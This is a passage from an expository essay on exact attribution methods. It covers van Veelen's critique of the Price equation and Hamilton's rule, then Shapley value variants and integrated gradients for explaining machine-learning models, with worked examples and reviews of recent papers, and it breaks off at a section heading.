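Van Veelen applied both to two simulated populations of asexual parents, with 2,500 parents at each p-score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Parents had 1 + p offspring on average in the first population, as in Model A, and 1 + p² in the second, as in Model B. For these parents, Var(p) and Cov(p, p²) are both 0.1, so the totals are easy to check.

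| Average offspring | Model fitted | β1 | β2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + p | A | 0.982 | none | 0.0982 |
| 1 + p | B | 0.998 | −0.016 | 0.0982 |
| 1 + p² | A | 0.984 | none | 0.0984 |
| 1 + p² | B | 0.040 | 0.944 | 0.0984 |

Both models necessarily give the correct total for both populations. Model B does little harm when fitness is really linear, because its extra coefficient is close to zero. But when fitness is really quadratic, Model A gives a linear effect of 0.984, although the true value is 0. Model A gives almost the same slope for the linear population, so neither the total nor the slope shows which process produced the offspring. A plot of fitness against p-score or an ordinary statistical test would show the difference.

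Van Veelen also describes a symptom of having the wrong model: quantities that the equation treats as constants change with the makeup of the population. When fitness is quadratic, the slope from Model A works out as

β1 + β2·Cov(p, p²)/Var(p)

with the true values of β1 and β2. If fitness is 1 + p² and the parents' p-scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, this slope is 0.5. If they are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, it is 1.5. Apart from sampling noise, the coefficients from Model B are 0 and 1 in both cases.

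Biologists have often called such drifting coefficients dynamic insufficiency, but van Veelen argues that this confuses two problems. Drifting coefficients mean that someone has fitted the wrong model. A model that perfectly describes how fitness depends on an individual's genes and its partner's can still be dynamically insufficient if it doesn't specify who will pair up with whom in the next generation.

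His treatment of social behavior is similar. A rule with one coefficient, for the individual's own genes, is a special case of Hamilton's rule. Hamilton's rule is in turn a special case of one that David Queller proposed in 1985, which adds a coefficient for the interaction between partners. All three give the right direction of selection in every population. But in Birch's game, only the coefficients of Queller's rule stay the same in every row of the table, at −2 for the cost, 4 for the benefit and −8 for the interaction.

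For this reason, van Veelen wants biologists to stop testing whether Hamilton's rule holds. A 2014 review covered twelve such tests, and he says all of them assumed the regression version could fail, which it can't. He wants biologists to find out instead what form the fitness function takes for each behavior and species.

Checking for constant coefficients can expose a wrong model, which checking for an exact total cannot, but some wrong models also have constant coefficients. Suppose a behavior lowers the actor's fitness by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and relatedness is 1/2. A model that leaves out the partner gives the individual's own genes a slope of −1 + 3/2 = 0.5, as if the behavior were good for the actor. This slope stays at 0.5 however common the behavior becomes, as long as relatedness does not change. To discover the error, we would have to change who interacts with whom,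 and we would only think to do that if we suspected that partners matter.

### What the reviewers disputed

The journal *eLife* published the reviews of van Veelen's paper along with his replies. The editors called the first version valuable but "not entirely new", and in their final assessment they called the paper a "landmark contribution".

One reviewer objected that Hamilton's rule is already exact and fully general, so there was nothing to generalize, and that others had already tried polynomial versions. Van Veelen answered that he had repeatedly said in the paper that the rule is general, and that he had generalized the choice of statistical model. A second reviewer agreed with him about this. A third liked the theory but doubted that it would be practical, because field biologists rarely manage to estimate all the quantities in even the ordinary rule.

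The second reviewer also objected that the new covariance equation applies in exactly the same cases as Price's, so it isn't a generalization. Van Veelen conceded this but kept the name, because the versions with regression coefficients do generalize Price's regression equation. The reviewer added that many users of the Price equation say they are only describing a population or rearranging algebra, not inferring a model. It also isn't obvious that a real population has a "true model" to infer.

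The reviewer proposed treating the terms as descriptions of the population at hand, and applying the usual standards of statistical inference to any predictions or causal conclusions drawn from them. Van Veelen replied that description alone is not serious empirical work, and that doubts about which model is right become doubts about which equation to use. The reviewer's proposal seems sound, and it doesn't assume that a true model exists. A model that correctly predicts what happens in other populations would be enough for many purposes. Causal conclusions require more than a good fit, though, as the fairy-wren study showed.

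In the same replies, van Veelen complains that he asked a simple question, how the Price equation helps anyone derive a prediction from a model's assumptions, and that Frank answered with philosophy about abstraction. He also notes that the equation is most harmless in papers that would lose nothing by leaving it out. Frank could accept that, since he has never claimed the equation solves problems other methods can't.

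### A framework like kinematics

Some philosophers agree that the equation is nearly empty and consider this an advantage. Luque and Baravalle (2021), in *The mirror of physics*, compare it to Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. They hold that this law does little more than define force until physicists add specific laws, such as Hooke's law for springs. It was useful because it showed physicists where to look. Likewise, the Price equation shows that, without immigration, the average value of a trait in a population can change only if some individuals leave more descendants than others or if descendants differ from their ancestors. Biologists can then look for causes of each.

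As an example, they cite an extended Price equation that Coulson and Tuljapurkar derived in 2008 for populations of mixed ages. In a population of red deer, survival strongly favored some trait values over others, but the average trait value did not change because differences between parents and offspring canceled the effect. Without the decomposition, it might have looked as though nothing was happening. Further research was needed to explain why the offspring differed from their parents.

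Baravalle, Roffé and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Price*, prefer to compare the Price equation to Galileo's kinematics, which describes how objects move without mentioning forces. They conclude that the equation describes evolution but is "not explanatory in itself". A related talk, *Kinematic and dynamical aspects of the Price equation*, attributes much of the disagreement to people mistaking a description for an explanation.

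The Price equation is like the definition of average speed as distance divided by time, in that no measurement could conflict with it. Newton's second law is different, because we can measure a force independently, with a spring for example, and check whether it produces the acceleration the law predicts. Kinematics is a closer comparison than Newton's law, but even kinematics includes claims that could have been false, such as Galileo's law that the distance an object falls from rest is proportional to the square of the time.

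That definition is true of everything that moves, and nobody objects to it on that ground, but it doesn't explain why a dropped stone speeds up. Newton explained that with a law of gravitation, which could have been wrong, and was slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit. In evolutionary biology, the corresponding claims are that fitness rises in proportion to the p-score, or that the effects of two partners add up. The first was false in van Veelen's second population and the second was false in Birch's game, but the Price equation held exactly in both.

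## Shapley values and the meaning of removing a feature

The Shapley value divides a total exactly among contributors who may interact. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form teams and each team earns some amount. Unlike the Price equation, which needs only a record of what happened, a Shapley value depends on what every possible team would earn, including teams that never formed. In machine learning, the players are usually a model's input features and the earnings are its output, so someone has to decide what the model outputs when some features are missing.

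### Why the shares add up

Let v(S) be the amount that team S earns. The function v is the value function. Suppose the players join one at a time, and we credit each with the increase in earnings when it joins. If three players join in the order 2, 3, 1, their credits are

v(2) − v(∅)  
v(2,3) − v(2)  
v(1,2,3) − v(2,3)

where ∅ is the empty team. When we add these up, v(2) and v(2,3) cancel, which leaves v(1,2,3) − v(∅). The same thing happens in any other order. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, and since the credits have the same sum in every order, the averages have that sum too.

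With n players, grouping the orders by which team S is already present when player i joins gives the usual formula:

φ_i = sum over all S without i of [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly those players come before i. For the alarm that needs both switches, whichever switch comes second gets all the credit, so each gets 1/2 on average.

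Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Shapley Values* that any other weighting of the orders would be just as exact. The case for equal weights rests on four axioms. Efficiency is another name for completeness. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every team. The null player axiom requires a share of zero for a player who never adds anything. Linearity requires that when we add two games together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of their shares in the two games.

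Shapley proved that only one method satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains the proof, which uses simple games where a team earns 1 if it contains every member of some group, and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group are null players and get nothing. Symmetry and efficiency require the members to split the 1 equally. Any game that gives the empty team nothing is a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines how to divide its value too. So when a group achieves something only by acting together, the Shapley value splits it equally among the members.

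### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

A loan model can't run on an applicant's income alone, because it expects a number for every feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of attribution. One option is to take the missing features from a single reference input, as with the alarm's switches, which were off in the baseline. The two main alternatives average over many inputs:

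conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over inputs that match the known features  
interventional: v(S) = average of f with the known features set by hand and the rest drawn as if nothing were known

These ways of removing a feature agree only when the features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much they can differ, using a model that returns its first feature, f = x1. In the example, x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the Shapley values of the two features must sum to 1/2.

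| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shares of x1 and x2 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 0 |

The columns differ only where x2 alone is known. If we observe that x2 is 1, we know that x1 is also 1, but if we set x2 to 1 ourselves, x1 is still random. Both splits are exact, but only the interventional one shows that the model ignores x2. The conditional shares would still be 1/4 each if f were x2 or the average of the two features.

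Feature x2 gets a share even though the model never uses it. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because the axiom applies to the game v, not the model f, and x2 is not a null player in the conditional game. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) likewise found that a linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten features, yet all seven got nonzero conditional shares. They concluded that having so many possible value functions makes the uniqueness theorem "meaningless". That seems too strong, since the theorem still holds for each game, although it gives no basis for choosing between games.

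A feature can also have an interventional share of 0 and still affect the output. *Null importance* (2026) proves that a feature gets a zero share if intervening on it never changes the value function, but the converse can fail. For example, a staircase light may have a switch at each end, where flipping either switch always changes the light. The light is off at the baseline, where both switches are off, and also off now, with both on. Each switch gets +1 when it is flipped first, because it turns the light on, and −1 when it is flipped second, because it turns the light off. Its share is the average over the two orders, which is 0.

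### True to the model or to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional choice is correct. They distinguish an algorithm's inputs from the real-world features those inputs describe. An applicant's income may be related to their age and savings, but anyone with access to the bank's software can change the income entry without changing the others. The entries cause the output, and we need no other causal knowledge to work out how setting some of them would affect it.

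Janzing and colleagues aimed their argument at SHAP, the most widely used Shapley method for machine learning. The 2017 SHAP paper had proposed conditional values but approximated them with interventional ones, which were easier to compute. They wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" the approximation. The interventional view has since become dominant, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). It is now the default in TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for models built from decision trees, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

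The main objection is that interventions create inputs that could never occur. In the coin example, the interventional column depends on the model's output at (1, 0), which is not in the data. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census records, where the procedure can combine "never married" with "husband". Training never constrained a neural network's output on such inputs, so it may be arbitrary.

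*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) also showed that a feature's interventional share can be zero even when the model's predictions still vary with that feature. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on the sex entry. The second network made the same predictions as the first for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional share for sex was zero. The conditional shares were similar for both networks. I think both results are correct. Changing the sex entry would no longer change the second network's predictions, but those predictions still differed between men and women in much the same way, presumably because other entries carry the same information.

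Each side has supporting experiments, but their standards of correctness tend to presuppose the answer. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and counted a share as correct if it equaled the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the interventional share. Frye and colleagues trained a detector to find outliers whose first five features broke a pattern shared by all twenty. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five got the largest shares. Interventional explanations were wrong in a quarter of cases with the least noise and two-thirds with the most, and conditional ones did much better. But the researchers based this standard on how they generated the data, not on how the detector works.

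Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between interventional and conditional shares depends on what one wants to know. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when interventional shares determined the ranking. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, whose activity is often correlated. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so conditional shares, which spread the credit, recovered more of the 40. Interventional shares did about as well with a model that spread its coefficients over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while computing the conditional shares took six hours.

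Neither ranking shows which genes affect the drug response, because a gene can predict it in the way that a barometer predicts a storm.

### When one feature causes another

Editing an entry in the bank's software is not the same as changing an applicant's life. If someone gets a better-paid job, their savings will probably grow as well, and the bank's model will respond to both. Heskes and colleagues therefore define causal Shapley values, in which the missing features respond to the known ones as they would in the real world:

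v(S) = average of f(X) given do(known features = their values)

In the coin example, the shares now depend on how the coins came to match, even though the data and the model stay the same. If x2 is copied from x1, or both are copied from a third coin, setting x2 by hand doesn't change x1, and the shares are 1/2 and 0. If x1 is copied from x2, setting x2 to 1 makes x1 equal 1 too, and the shares are 1/4 and 1/4.

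When x1 is copied from x2, setting x2 to 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. This total effect of 1/2 is twice x2's share, because x1 comes first in half of the orders and is assigned the whole increase in those. So even a value function based on the correct causal model doesn't make the shares equal to causal effects. *Asymmetric Shapley values* proposes averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Then x2 gets 1/2 and x1 gets 0, even though x1 is the only feature the model uses.

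Heskes and colleagues illustrate the choice with bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Their model predicted similar numbers of rentals for October 10 and December 3, 2012. Both days were about 13°C, which is fairly cold for October and warm for December. Interventional shares gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mostly on temperature. Asymmetric shares put most of the emphasis on the season, and causal Shapley values fell in between. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal Shapley values for this example but say the right choice may depend on the context.

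Calculating these numbers required assuming that the season affects the weather and not the other way around. That is easy to accept for bike rentals, but it would be much harder to put income, debts and savings in a causal order.

### Correlated features and retrained models

The discussion so far has assumed a single trained model. When two features carry nearly the same information, training can produce a model that relies on either one, and the random seed may determine which. In a lending model, income might be the most important feature after one training run and the debt-to-income ratio after the next.

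*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if, for any two features in a correlated group, some model attributes more to the first and another attributes more to the second. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions summing to a total.

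To prove this, suppose one training run produces f = x1 and another produces f = x2. A complete ranking must put one feature first, say x1. If the ranking is also stable, it must put x1 first for the second model too. But that model's interventional attributions are larger for x2, so the ranking isn't faithful to it.

The theorem doesn't apply if training always produces the same model or has a built-in preference for some features, or if a ranking may contain ties. Conditional values always tie when one feature is an exact copy of another, but Caraker and colleagues argue that these values don't avoid the problem for imperfectly correlated features with equal causal effects. They checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their formulas for the size of the problem are very rough. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees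 one after another, the formula implies that with a correlation of 0.9, the trees should use the dominant feature about 5.3 times as often as the other. The measured ratios ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

Unstable attributions aren't necessarily wrong, because accurate attributions should differ if one model uses x1 and the other uses x2. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over 25 or more retrained models, so that interchangeable features receive roughly equal values. For the models f = x1 and f = x2, this gives each feature an average of 1/4. The averages fairly summarize what training tends to produce, but neither model uses both features.

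### Measuring the whole game

With only a few players, researchers can sometimes build every possible team and measure its score. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) did this to study how reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, improves language models that answer questions using a search engine. The paper divided the agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing search queries, and writing the final answer. For each role, either the trained model or its untrained predecessor produced the text, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible agents. Each agent answered the same 1,000 questions with live searches, and its score was the percentage of its answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

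Here, removing a role means giving it to the untrained model. Each model continues from whatever text the other has written, so later steps can respond to the swap. The resulting text may be unlike anything either model would have written alone, much like the spliced census records, but the scores come from agents that were actually run.

To describe how the roles combine, Chandradevan and colleagues use interaction terms. For reasoning (R) and decision (D), the term is

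m(R,D) = v(R,D) − v(R) − v(D) + v(∅)

The term for two roles is their joint gain minus what each role gains alone. The term for three or four roles is their joint gain minus the terms for all smaller groups of those roles. The 15 terms, including the four for single roles, are the weights on the simple games in Shapley's proof. They sum to the total gain, and together with the untrained agent's score they determine all 16 scores. A role's Shapley value is the sum of its own term, half of each two-role term that includes it, a third of each such three-role term and a quarter of the four-role term.

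Training raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, by 31.6 points on the NQ question set. Giving the trained model control of reasoning alone raised the score by only 0.1 points, and giving it control of decisions alone lowered the score by 2.5. Giving it control of both raised the score by 6.4, so the interaction between them, m(R,D), was 8.8. Reasoning's Shapley value was 10.3.

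The sum of all the terms that include reasoning is the number of points the fully trained agent would lose if the untrained model took over its reasoning. The table compares this loss with the other two numbers for three models on NQ. "Instruct" marks a version already trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Reasoning added to untrained agent | Reasoning removed from trained agent | Shapley value |
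|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 18.8 | 24.5 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 11.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 0.1 | 25.7 | 10.3 |

The Shapley value is a reasonable guide to the effects of both swaps for the first model, but it is far from either effect for Llama. Adding trained reasoning to the untrained Llama agent gives it almost no benefit, but removing that reasoning from the trained agent would eliminate most of its gain. The second model shows the opposite pattern because its trained roles partly substitute for one another.

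This matters for one of the work's main conclusions, that better search queries account for at most 15% of the gain. (Three entries in the published tables are 16%.) For Llama on NQ, the queries' share is 4.8 points, or 15%. That small share doesn't mean the queries could be left untrained, because the interaction terms imply that the trained agent would lose 11.4 points, more than a third of the gain, if the untrained model wrote its queries.

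Averaging does make Shapley values less noisy than the four-role interaction term. Repeated runs of the same agent vary by about a point. If that is the typical error of each score and the errors are independent, a Shapley value has an error of about 0.6 points, because it averages over all 16 scores. The four-role interaction term adds and subtracts the same scores at full weight, so its error is about 4 points. Llama's four-role term of 2.8 could easily be noise, while its m(R,D) of 8.8, which uses only four scores, probably isn't.

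Even a precise share for a role doesn't show what the model learned to do in that role. Chandradevan and colleagues replaced the trained model's decisions with a fixed number of searches, and the best fixed number performed within a point of the full agent. The model therefore seems to have learned how many searches usually suffice rather than when to stop on a particular question. For the larger model Qwen2.5-7B, the answer role's share on NQ fell from 38% to −5% under more lenient scoring, so most of its apparent skill at answering came from learning to put the answer in the required format.

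## Integrated gradients and the choice of path and baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients. Where a Shapley value calculation switches features on one at a time, this method moves all the features from the baseline to the input together, in small steps, and adds up each feature's effect along the way. It usually needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

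The gradient at the input alone can be misleading. Suppose a network's output equals x as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 2 gives this difference of 1.

For an input x and a baseline b, feature i's share is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i dt, with the gradient taken at b + t(x − b)

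Integrated gradients multiplies a feature's difference from its baseline value by its average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

### Where the exactness comes from

Let γ(t) be any smooth path that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the input when t = 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along the path at the rate

df/dt = sum over i of ∂f/∂x_i · dγ_i/dt

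Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(b) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and a sum of integrals on the right, one for each feature. In a path method, each feature's share is its integral. The shares therefore add up to f(x) − f(b) for every path from b to x and every reasonably smooth function. Integrated gradients is the path method that uses the straight line.

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so the total is slightly off. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and taking more steps if the error is too large.

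The shares also don't depend on how a network computes its output. Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same gradients, and so the same shares. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and consider it a virtue, because training can arrive at different weights for the same function. But integrated gradients therefore can't distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same function, just as flipping the switches can't distinguish the alarm with a single wire from the one with a chip. The researchers acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

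### One function and many exact splits

Take f = x1·x2², with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 1), so the two features' shares must sum to 1. The gradient is x2² for x1 and 2·x1·x2 for x2. On the straight path both features equal t, so the shares are ∫t² dt = 1/3 and ∫2t² dt = 2/3. If x1 instead moves to 1 before x2 changes, its gradient is zero because x2 is still 0, so x1's share is 0 and x2's is 1.

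| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| x1 first, then x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two previous rows (Shapley values) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One lap around the square, then straight | 4/3 | −1/3 |

Each lap goes from (0, 0) through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) and back to (0, 0). It adds 1 to the share of x1 and subtracts 1 from the share of x2.

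Setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Halving x1 lowers the output by 1/2, and halving x2 lowers it by 3/4. No row of the table contains either pair of differences, (1, 1) or (1/2, 3/4).

Even with the path fixed, there are many ways to divide the output. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes a general scheme that splits the change in output at each step using any weights that sum to one. In this example, weights proportional to the gradients give 1/3 and 2/3, weights proportional to the squared gradients give 1/5 and 4/5, and equal weights, which don't depend on the gradients, give 1/2 and 1/2.

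Their own method has a setting that makes the weights more or less equal. Across several image networks, the method's attributions were about 47 times as stable under tiny changes to the image as those of the next-best method, and it did about as well on tests of whether highly ranked pixels affect the output. Some of the extra stability is unsurprising, since equal weights would hardly change with the image. The method also gives every pixel a positive weight, so even a pixel the network ignores can receive a share of the attribution.

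Such choices matter for real networks too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### What singles out the straight path

Economists faced this problem when dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. The straight path corresponds to the method Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1974.

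Sundararajan and colleagues used this theorem to argue that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and a dummy axiom, which assigns zero attribution to any feature that does not affect the function's output. They added that only the straight path always treats interchangeable features alike.

Both steps had gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* that Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. The theorem therefore doesn't cover laps around the square. Averages over several paths also satisfy the axioms, and Shapley values are one such average. The symmetry requirement applies only when two features have equal values and equal baselines, so a path can bend in all other cases.

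*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closed the gaps with four theorems, each of which derives the straight path from a different set of axioms.

| Methods considered | Main conditions that select the straight path |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Interchangeable features get equal shares, and changing a feature's units changes no share |
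| All methods with a baseline | Units don't matter, and if the output depends only on the sum of the features, shares are proportional to their values |
| All methods with a baseline | A feature whose gradient is everywhere at least as large as another's gets at least as large a share per unit of change |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | A product of powers is divided in proportion to the exponents, and other functions follow by approximation |

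The second and third theorems also assume completeness and linearity.

The gradient condition in the third theorem comes closest to a causal requirement, because a gradient is the effect of a small intervention on an input. But the condition only requires a feature's share per unit to lie within the range of its gradients between the baseline and the input. For x1·x2², this allows any value from 0 to 1 for x1 and from 0 to 2 for x2. The dummy axiom also has some causal content, since intervening on a feature the model ignores cannot change the output. The remaining conditions concern units, fairness or the right way to divide a product.

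Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the function x1¹⁰⁰·x2, with a baseline of 0 for both features. Integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of the output to x1 and the rest to x2. They find this division equitable and call the equal Shapley split naive, but setting either feature to 0 removes the entire output.

None of the axioms requires a feature's share to equal the effect of resetting that feature. For x1·x2², completeness prevents this from holding for both features at once, as it did for the alarm that needs both switches.

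Sundararajan and colleagues discuss another case, the function min(x1, x2) with inputs 1 and 3. Similarly, a workshop with one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels can build one bicycle. Integrated gradients gives the frame all the credit, because frames are the scarcer part all along the straight path. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between the frame and the wheels. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. The integrated gradients answer is more useful for deciding what to buy next, since another frame would allow another bicycle and more wheels would not. But the wheels' share of zero doesn't mean that the workshop could build bicycles without them.

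### Choosing the baseline

The next table compares four baselines for the same function x1·x2², input (1, 1) and straight path. The function is 0 at each baseline, so the shares always sum to 1.

| Baseline | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 7/3 | −4/3 |

With the last baseline, x2 falls from 2 to 1 on its way to the input, and its share becomes negative.

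Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, which all four satisfy. They also want the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, and suggest a black image for object recognition networks. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula for a pixel's share into two factors, the pixel's distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. With a black baseline, however, the distance is zero for any black pixel in the photograph, so its share is zero no matter how much the network relies on it. In a picture of a pure black cat, the cat would get no credit for the label "cat".

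For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline that replaces the vector representing each word with zeros. No actual word has an all-zero vector, but the paper reports that this baseline works well and suggests that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because it clarifies what question the attribution answers. It also warns that an average state of a physical system may never occur. Even a path between two realistic states can pass through impossible ones. A network's gradients at those impossible states may be as arbitrary as its outputs on the spliced census records.

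When the output is flat along the whole path, integrated gradients makes every share zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) presents this as a failure, but the output is the same at both ends of the path, so there is no difference to divide. A baseline on the other side of the flat region would give nonzero shares because it would change the comparison being explained.

### A causal graph that the total cannot check

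Ordinary integrated gradients gives credit only to features that directly affect the network's output. Biologists may be more interested in upstream causes, such as a transcription factor, a protein that regulates the activity of other genes. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) therefore let each feature's movement along the path depend on its causes. The user supplies a causal graph, and a surrogate model learns to predict each feature from its causes. Those causes receive credit for the part of the feature's change that the surrogate accounts for.

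For example, suppose a network returns x2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). If the graph has an arrow from x1 to x2 and the surrogate predicts x2 = a·x1, the shares are a for x1 and 1 − a for x2, which sum to 1 for any a. A good surrogate might have a = 0.8, while a very poor one with a = 5 would give shares of 5 and −4. If the arrow points the other way, the shares are 0 and 1.

Michiels and colleagues prove that the shares are complete for any causal graph without cycles, whether the mechanisms are the true ones or learned surrogates. The proof again applies the fundamental theorem of calculus, which holds however the path was built, so a correct total doesn't show that the graph is correct.

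Michiels and colleagues also ran a test that their method could have failed. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 features and a known causal model, they changed each feature from its baseline value to its actual value and calculated the total effect on a trained model's prediction. They compared rankings rather than amounts because causal effects need not add up to the total change in the prediction. For features not caused by any of the others, causal integrated gradients ranked these effects almost perfectly, and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. Yet the ordinary method's attributions added up to the total change far more accurately, with errors below 0.00001%, compared with 0.14% to 0.20% for the causal method. This test used the true causal mechanisms, but learned surrogates did nearly as well.

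They also tested damaged graphs on simulated gene data. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, the method scored 98 with the intact graph at finding the transcription factors that drove the simulation. The score fell to 70 when they removed three-quarters of the arrows among the driving genes, and to 51 when they reversed three-quarters of them. Adding false arrows lowered it only to 94. The completeness proof applies to all of these graphs.

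The evidence from real cells is weaker. The cells came from an experiment with interferon-β, a protein that triggers antiviral defenses, and nobody knows the true graph. Causal integrated gradients ranked transcription factors that seemed to respond to the interferon higher than two other methods did. But only 34% to 52% of its top ten genes clearly changed activity, compared with 94% to 100% for the other methods. Michiels and colleagues explain that upstream regulators often change little themselves. This is plausible, but the method is designed to move credit upstream, and they inferred which factors respond from the same dataset. They recommend altering individual transcription factors, which the experiment didn't do, before drawing biological conclusions.

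They describe the method as "true to the data rather than to the model", even when the graph is right. If x1 completely determines x2 in the example above, then a = 1 and x2 gets no credit, as happened with asymmetric Shapley values for the copied coins. An unobserved common cause can also distort the shares, because the method counts that cause's influence as the feature's own direct effect.

### Should the shares have to add up?

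Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, so the ranking alone cannot set the scale. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that completeness sets the scale and also gives the signs a meaning. An attribution of −0.2 means that the feature contributed a decrease of 0.2 to the change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues write that a full accounting is clearly desirable when people use a model's output as an amount, such as an insurance premium.

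In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) find the insistence on completeness "difficult to get behind". They distinguish attribution, the amount of the output credited to a feature, from influence, the output's sensitivity to that feature. They measure influence by averaging the gradient over whichever inputs they want to explain. For x1·x2² at the input (1, 1), the influences are 1 and 2, which sum to 3. They correctly predict that lowering x1 by 0.01 reduces the output by 0.01, and that lowering x2 by the same amount reduces it by about 0.02. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives 1/3 and 2/3, which have the same ratio but are a third of the size because completeness requires them to sum to 1.

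Influence has a definite scale and sign without completeness, because one of its axioms requires each feature's influence in a linear model to equal that feature's coefficient. Leino and colleagues also point to two measures of power from game theory, only one of which is complete. The appropriate measure depends on how statistically independent the inputs are.

One study tested influence by ablating units inside an image network. The researchers kept the units in one layer that were most influential for a class and set the rest to zero. The network then recognized 71% of chainsaw pictures, up from 14%, compared with 21% when the researchers chose units by activity instead. They tried different numbers of units and reported the best result, so these gains are probably somewhat optimistic. Still, the test could have failed even with correct arithmetic, unlike a completeness check.

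Like the derivatives that Glymour proposed for the Price equation, however, influence is unreliable for large changes. Extrapolating from an influence of 2 would predict that halving x2 eliminates the output, but a quarter of it remains. An insurer who has to itemize a premium may well want shares that add up, but those shares don't show what a customer would pay with a different car. To find that out, the insurer has to change that entry and run the model again. A theorem about complete and linear methods makes this limitation more general.

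## What a complete attribution cannot tell about changed inputs

When a bank's model turns down an applicant and debt has a share of −0.2, that share compares the application with a baseline. Advising the applicant to pay off some debt requires predicting the effect of a different change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that for moderately rich classes of models, complete and linear attributions can be no better than guessing at such predictions.

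### Four models with one feature

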